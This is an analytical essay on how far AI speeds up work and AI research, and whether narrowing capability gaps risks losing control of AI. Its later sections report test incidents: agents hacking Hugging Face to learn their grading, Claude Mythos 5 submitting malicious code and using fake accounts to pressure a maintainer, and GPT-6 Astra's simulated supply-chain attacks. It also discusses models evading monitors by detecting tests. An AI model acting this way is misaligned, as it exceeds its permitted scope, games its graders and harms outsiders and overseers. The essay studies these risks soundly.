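Agents that do most of a job very quickly can still speed up the whole job only modestly. Take a project that needs 100 hours of work. If AI does 80 of those hours' work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20 unchanged, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it can never run more than five times as fast. In general,

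speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original hours that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes them. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of hours AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
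| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The remaining hours go to the bottleneck tasks, which take up 71% of the 28-hour version of the project, up from 20% before. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and limit progress.

In the table, raising AI's share of the hours from 50% to 80% increases the upper limit only from 2 to 5, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the limit from 20 to 100. So the last few tasks on a list of unsolved tasks could increase output more than all the earlier ones. If AI eventually learns these bottleneck tasks too, slow growth in output today is weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

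Economists study the same problem with weak-link models, in which the weakest task limits the whole chain. One example is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies similar reasoning to automation and argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

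Tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit total output less when people can replace them with tasks that it does. If they can, a worker who spends 80% of the week on tasks that AI speeds up tenfold gets 8.2 times as much done with the same schedule, and could get ten times as much done by dropping the slow tasks. If every unit of output needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions, the worker gets 3.6 times as much done. Most work lies somewhere in between. A software team can't skip security checks, but it might build three rough versions of a product instead of discussing one at length.

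AI can also create more of the slow work. If there is more code to review and people have to spend 30 hours on the rest of the project instead of 20, the total is 38 hours and the speed-up falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found such a gap in software. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The simple model above would give the same rise in releases if coding made up about 36% of the work of a release and nothing else got faster. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%.

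That reading relies on the 180% figure, which is the top of a range. Each release may also contain more than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The flat downloads could instead reflect the limited time people have for new software, which neither more code nor better AI programming would increase.

### Whether AI research has the same problem

If bottlenecks also held back AI research, they would undermine forecasts in which AI automates that research and then quickly fixes its own weaknesses. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's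 models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. The other is that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

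METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check the most important reasons for that guess because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says the information could help other AI developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check that conclusion either.

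METR's estimate doesn't mean that bottlenecks are absent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to produce a doubling overall. She wasn't involved in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
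2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold speed-up. If Cotra is right, a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' work has only doubled the rate of progress, so a large bottleneck has limited the acceleration without stopping it.

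How much AI could speed up algorithmic progress depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Cotra assumes it partly can. On that assumption, making researchers' work 100 times as fast would make algorithms improve ten times as fast, before allowing for the easy discoveries running out. In a strict weak-link model where experiments take up half of research time, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast, however clever the AI. The growth figures METR could publish are too imprecise to show which model is closer to reality.

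dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the same graph also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR later examined a similar acceleration in OpenAI's training data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the results of two years of ordinary human research arrived at about the same time at OpenAI, just as the company resumed training larger models. Neither explanation rules out help from AI, but under either one the recent pace would be a poor guide to next year's.

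*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, looked at public progress in algorithms for seven well-documented optimisation problems. These included how quickly people can train a small language model and how strong the chess program Stockfish is. None showed a clear acceleration like those in mathematics and the discovery of security flaws, although AI had contributed to two of the records. Public projects have much less computing power than Anthropic, so they might not show a speed-up that depends on running thousands of agents.

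In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

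The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it refers to a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number. But the report may have been out of date by the end of November if the effect is recent. Google and Anthropic may also have had different experiences, since they use different models and measure progress on different indexes.

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though perhaps by much less than a factor of two. The evidence for an industry-wide speedup is weaker. A published index from each company, with the same tests and a consistent record since 2024, would help more than another estimate of how much code AI writes. The index would also need to cover tasks that are hard to specify, because METR's doubling applies only to well-specified ones.

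### What a shorter list would mean for jobs

Most jobs combine many tasks, so an employer who automates some of them usually changes the job before eliminating it. Mertens and colleagues point out that wages can then go up or down. If AI takes over the routine parts of a specialist's work, the specialist can spend more time on the parts few people can do. If it takes over the parts that required expertise, many more people can do what is left, so pay is likely to fall.

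A shorter list of unsolved tasks means employers have to rely on people for fewer things. But we can't tell from the list whether AI is cheap enough to use, whether a company can give it the necessary information, or how much more of a service customers will buy when the price falls. These things can differ between two jobs that AI can do equally well.

People might still have some paid work even if the list of unsolved tasks were empty. The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why this could be true even if machines were more productive than people at every economically useful task. The least intuitive is comparative advantage, the idea that it is efficient for each worker or machine to do the tasks that require giving up the least other work.

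Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or make 20 care visits in a day, while a person can draft two contracts or make four visits. The machine is better at both. But a visit takes the machine as long as drafting five contracts, while it takes a person only as long as drafting half a contract. As long as there aren't enough machines to do everything, more gets done if people make the visits.

This reasoning implies that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. The machine could make the person's four visits in a fifth of a day. If anyone can rent another machine for $100 a day, no employer has to pay a person more than $20 a day for those visits. Susskind notes that economists disagree about whether wages would rise or collapse under these conditions.

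His second reason is that customers may prefer a person. Chess became more popular after computers could beat every human player, because spectators care about what people can achieve. Someone who is dying may want the company of a person who can feel for them, rather than a machine that only recognises their emotions. But preferences can change, particularly if the automated version becomes far better or cheaper. A patient who prefers a human doctor today may not insist on one if the machine misses far fewer cancers.

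Susskind's last reason is moral. Many people think a human being should decide whether to fire a weapon or send someone to prison, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Unlike someone who wants human judges only because they currently make better decisions, someone who thinks that only a person can rightly judge another has a reason to keep them however well machines score on tests. As long as the law takes the second view, judges will have paid work, and a change in the law would threaten that work more than a new benchmark record would.

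## Whether narrowing gaps would mean losing control of AI

Laws that reserve some jobs for people work only as long as people can make and enforce them. Whether a shrinking list of unsolved tasks means people are getting closer to losing that power depends on what losing control would involve, and on how much of that depends on how capable AI is.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest attempt to pool expert opinion. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the experts think AI systems could escape anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely about how likely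 that is.

AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the AI systems of the time weren't capable enough for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It came out in February 2026, before GPT-6 and the incidents described below, so its assessment of AI capabilities may be out of date.

Loss of control comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). An agent that breaks into one company's servers and stops when someone switches it off is low on both scales. The scenarios that worry people most are high on both, but they differ in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a range from AI systems quickly copying themselves out of their owners' reach to people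 gradually losing their influence over years.

### Four premises

To get from "AI can do nearly every task" to "people lose control of AI", an argument needs at least four premises:

1. AI has the particular abilities that taking control would require.
2. Some AI systems are disposed to act against people's wishes.
3. Those systems have access to enough money, machines or institutions for their actions to matter.
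4. People try to correct or stop them and fail.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly specifies three sets of conditions that must hold for an AI to seek power.

A list of unsolved tasks is direct evidence only about the first premise, and most of the tasks are irrelevant even to that. AI could acquire the few abilities that matter while thousands of other tasks remained unsolved.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the list might matter. Suppose the four premises have probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 1.6%. If AI mastered every remaining task, the first probability would rise to 100%, but the chance that all four are true would rise only to 1.8%.

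That calculation keeps the other three probabilities fixed, which may be unrealistic. People give more access to a more useful system, and its work is harder to check when it knows more than they do. If greater ability raised each of those three probabilities to 50%, the total would be 12.5%, almost eight times as high.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that misalignment risk will rise rapidly around the point when AI can replace a large share of human mental work, because several sources of risk grow with ability. It also predicts that seriously harmful aims will become plausible in AI systems well before those systems have enough ability and access to make a takeover about as likely. If so, people would have a period in which they could discover and fix the problem.

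Much of the disagreement about control is therefore about the third and fourth premises, and whether people can keep capable systems from gaining power.

### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI, as they explain in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

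Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI. In chess, a person working with an AI adds almost nothing to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, because few depend on very fast calculation.

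Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps: greater ability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence are usually pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, making AI systems reliably act as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can do and keeping people in charge of them.

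Slow deployment gives people time to do this. A company has to turn a new model into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned factories around it. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but took more than two decades because developers could expand that practice only as far as safety allowed.

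At each stage, someone can refuse to go further or attach conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. Where a machine has to act faster than a person can, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology said that controlling AI without solving alignment didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. It also said that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so the speed of development is less of a concern.

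### What they have changed since

Events in 2026 challenged both of those claims. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI was still testing these agents and hadn't deployed them to customers.

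Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in some fields, such as cybersecurity. They no longer describe control as easy, and write that although known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run.

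They stand by much of the original view. They had predicted that dangerous behaviour would show up gradually, and they think it has, because the agents' conduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. This counts in their favour, because an early warning gives people a chance to respond.

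But the concession about testing weakens their argument the most. Slow deployment protects people because hospitals, regulators and customers all have to agree before AI gains influence. An AI company doesn't need their agreement to use its own models, so the 40 years it took to electrify factories doesn't limit how fast that company can change. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

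Known methods would have prevented the incident, which is also only partly reassuring. This shows that control was possible, and it is important evidence against the view that control is hopeless. But the fourth premise is true whenever control fails, including when a company neglects control because it is in a hurry.

### Losing control without uniform superiority

People can worry about losing control of AI without believing that it will become better than humans at everything. They can argue that a few abilities would be enough, especially if AI used them at great scale and speed.

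Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But when Epoch AI gave the same model tasks from its own staff, the model's work fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

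The test made hacking easier than usual. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, but it does show that AI can be very strong at hacking while still unreliable at office work. AISI also reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

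Hacking is likely to be one of AI's early strengths, because a program can easily check whether a model has got into a network. AI's remaining weaknesses in other tasks, such as running meetings or judging philosophical arguments, offer little protection against hacking.

Scale could matter as much as skill. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforces of leading AI companies would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task only 1% of the time. A benchmark would list it as a task AI can't do. But if 1,000 copies each made an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be

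1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Copies of a model share the same blind spots, and in METR's data, repeated attempts at a task mostly have the same result. Each attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice something. Making many attempts therefore helps most when failures are random and nobody is watching.

Speed is a separate problem. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares it to stopping a car. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react. If an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run began at midnight, it would be over by 5:18 a.m., before a security team that checks its records each morning had seen anything.

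A company can respond with automatic monitors that act at once, much like the reactor systems Narayanan and Kapoor describe. These work well for forbidden actions that can be detected with a simple rule. For subtler actions, the monitor probably has to be an AI system too, and control then depends on how far people can trust it.

### Handing over decisions

People could also give control away. The forum post *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives deferring to AI systems on most or all of the big decisions in running a company.

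Suppose a firm's managers check every recommendation its AI system makes. In the first year they overrule 2% of the recommendations, and half of those decisions turn out worse than the system's. Checking is expensive and has improved nothing on balance, so the firm sensibly stops. Its competitors do the same. Ten years later, the managers still have the legal right to overrule the system, but nobody at the firm knows enough to do so well, and switching the system off would ruin the business.

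This story doesn't need the second premise, because no AI system in it acts against anyone's wishes. The AI is also no better than the best managers. It only has to be cheaper than they are and good enough that checking its work seems a waste of money.

One reply is that owners already delegate to managers and consultants they don't fully understand, and keep control because they can dismiss them. That works if a replacement is available and someone can tell when results are bad. A firm would still meet both conditions if it kept staff who could run it without AI, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Keeping such staff costs money, so competition could discourage it unless a law or an insurer required it.

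The unsolved tasks give people some protection against a lasting loss of control. AI systems run on computers that people power, cool and repair, so they depend on those people as long as robots can't do that work. But an AI system might not need robots if it can get people to cooperate. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and get people's help by bargaining with, deceiving or blackmailing them.

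### Self-improvement as the link

AI research is the other ability that could matter by itself, because AI that kept improving itself might acquire all the rest. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous benefits but might also increase the risk of losing control. According to Kahn, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely.

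METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before seems to bring losing control of AI closer. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people might draw from it. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating by itself until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first is strong, since AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident in the second.

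His reason is that acceleration depends on a three-stage loop, and each stage has to be strong enough even if the supply of computer chips stays the same.

In the first stage, better models increase the amount and quality of research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in models recently led to a large increase in useful labour.

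At the second stage, more labour has to produce more research overall, which it may not do if researchers are waiting for experiments that need scarce chips. Davidson argues that progress at Anthropic couldn't have doubled if chips were already a strict limit, because growth in the supply of chips hasn't sped up. But the limit could still take effect later, which he always considered more likely. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, and researchers couldn't discover or use those methods without more chips.

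In the third stage, more research leads to better models. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should instead raise their estimate of this stage's strength, since something must explain the speed-up.

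A simplified version of the loop shows why one strong stage isn't enough. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to a model's score, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, where r is the product of the three stages' strengths. With strengths of 1.5, 0.8 and 1, r is 1.2, so the second round adds 12 points and the gains keep growing. If a shortage of chips cuts the second strength to 0.5, r falls to 0.75, so the second round adds only 7.5 points and the gains shrink toward zero.

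| r | Total gain after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 31 points | 38 points | 40 points |
| 1 | 50 points | 100 points | No limit |
| 1.2 | 74 points | 260 points | No limit |

The first two rows look fairly similar for the first few rounds, which is one reason the evidence so far can't settle the matter. Real progress wouldn't stop at 40 points, as it does in the first row, because companies would keep buying chips.

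I find Davidson's distinction more persuasive than his claim that one of the stages must be stronger. If part of the speed-up was a one-time gain from larger models, as dprkay suggested, that part needn't recur in the next round, and none of the three stages has to be stronger than Davidson thought. His argument about the second stage also relies on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence for that judgement.

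Others expect the loop to weaken. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and chips to a problem leads to more and more repetition and waste. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in the need for real-world experiments and in the rules and habits of institutions, so a better-designed model can't remove them. They concede that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

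Even an accelerating loop might improve AI's average ability more than it narrows the worst gaps. AI would then take longer to surpass humans at every task, but the risk of losing control might not be delayed if hacking and AI research were among the abilities that improved.

AI can become harder to control even if its progress doesn't accelerate by itself. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop, and he doesn't think society could cope with that. At three times the present speed, a year's progress takes four months. A team that needs six months to find and fix a model's dangerous behavior would still be working on that model when the company was training the one two generations later. The fourth premise therefore becomes more likely even if r is well below 1.

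### How models behave in tests

Evidence about the second premise comes mostly from tests, and some of it is worrying. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

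According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often the public version would misbehave, but it is better evidence of what the model tends to do when nothing blocks it, which is what the second premise is about.

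In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine an obvious defence of the model, that it thought the people weren't real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

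Newer Claude models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training, or the newer models could be detecting more often that they are in a test. The difference matters because an improvement that depends on detecting tests might disappear in real use.

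The improvement also doesn't extend to every company's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The evaluation was entirely simulated, and AISI had again turned off the safeguards.

Anthropic has looked for such conduct on a much larger scale. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a setup mistake gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude found the same four incidents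 and no others that were as serious.

Four cases among 481 million records suggest that such behaviour is very rare. But most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little chance to harm outsiders. Claude also did the review, and it could miss behaviour it is bad at recognising. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one of these incidents. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company finds concerning.

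In all of these cases, the models seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks with too little regard for the limits, which is very different from wanting to take over. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude didn't work with other agents or try to conceal what it had done. But the second premise doesn't require a desire for power. A system that will harm strangers to finish a task is acting against people's wishes, and the damage it could do grows with its abilities and access.

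### The dispute over pacing

If AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of correcting it, one response is to slow that growth. Some people building the most capable models now say they want this. In a 6 September essay, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

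Pachocki's main concern is monitoring. OpenAI and other companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work, and he says this is becoming less reliable. He expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. In the meantime, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He would also like governments to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into requirements, enforced by outside auditors or public agencies, and to make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

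Yet Pachocki thinks there is a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence. Kahn calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI would be more powerful AI. It need not be circular if a company uses its best models for security first and slows down elsewhere. But the company would need a way to decide which work counts as defence, and a model that is good at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

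OpenAI's experience shows how hard a partial slowdown is. In August, the company moved Astra to more secure systems after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. The Next Web reports that the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% the following week. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting Astra didn't slow the company's overall work much, though it may still have been worthwhile because it reduced that particular danger.

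In November, the same month as Pachocki's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

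The waiting period targets self-improvement by giving testers time to study a model before it is used to develop its successor. Its effect would depend on how quickly new models are developed. If each generation takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, assuming the company could do nothing useful in the meantime. If AI research sped up and each generation took two months, the same wait would at least double the cycle.

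Critics doubt the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and months of testing more easily than a small competitor can. But a rule can benefit a large company and also reduce a real risk. Exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier would answer much of the objection.

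Competition with other countries is a harder problem. At the United Nations in September, Trump said that whoever wins the race for "super intelligence" wins. AISI found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A single wait of two or three months would use up a large part of such a lead, and repeated waits could use up all of it unless Chinese companies waited too. This is a reason to seek an international agreement, as Pachocki does, and to doubt that one country would slow down for long without one.

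Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue superintelligence and utopian promises about AI both rely on misleading metaphors, which direct public concern to the wrong things and distort the law. The warning is useful, since "superintelligence" can suggest a single quality that gives a machine power over everything. But AISI's finding about fake accounts doesn't depend on any metaphor, because we can describe what the model did, and try to prevent it, without deciding whether it has a mind.

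Kapoor and Narayanan fall between the two camps. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they think standards for how companies govern themselves should be a main way of setting the pace of development. They would spend additional money on control before alignment, and on countering specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In 2025 they warned that drastic measures based on a fear of superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Liability and better control would be useful even in that case, so they are easier to agree on than a pause.

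### What would change each side's mind

Another break-in during a badly secured test would be weak evidence for either side, because both now expect careless companies to have them. Agents getting out of control at a company that had properly applied the known methods would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. So would a serious incident that went unnoticed for months, since they expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while it is still fairly harmless.

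They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The near-tie between professionals and bots in the Metaculus contest is consistent with that so far. If AI repeatedly beat such teams by a wide margin when the teams had AI tools of their own, that would suggest that human limits matter in more areas than chess.

People who fear a loss of control should worry less if AI takes over most of the research at several companies and progress then settles at a steady rate, because that would suggest that r is below 1, at least with the existing supply of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that they are more likely to be wrong if progress instead keeps speeding up while the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

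A company's response to a warning would also be informative. If it found a dangerous tendency in its best model and stopped training until it had fixed the cause, that would be evidence that people can still correct AI even when doing so means falling behind a competitor. If it kept training because the competitor wouldn't wait, the fourth premise would look more plausible, even if the model caused no harm.

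Evidence on disposition could come soonest, because AISI already has simulations it can repeat on each new model. If harmful conduct by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models fell steadily, including in tests the models couldn't tell from real work, the second premise would become harder to defend. A long list of things AI still can't do would not be very reassuring if harmful conduct rose as models got better at hacking, or fell only when they recognised a test.
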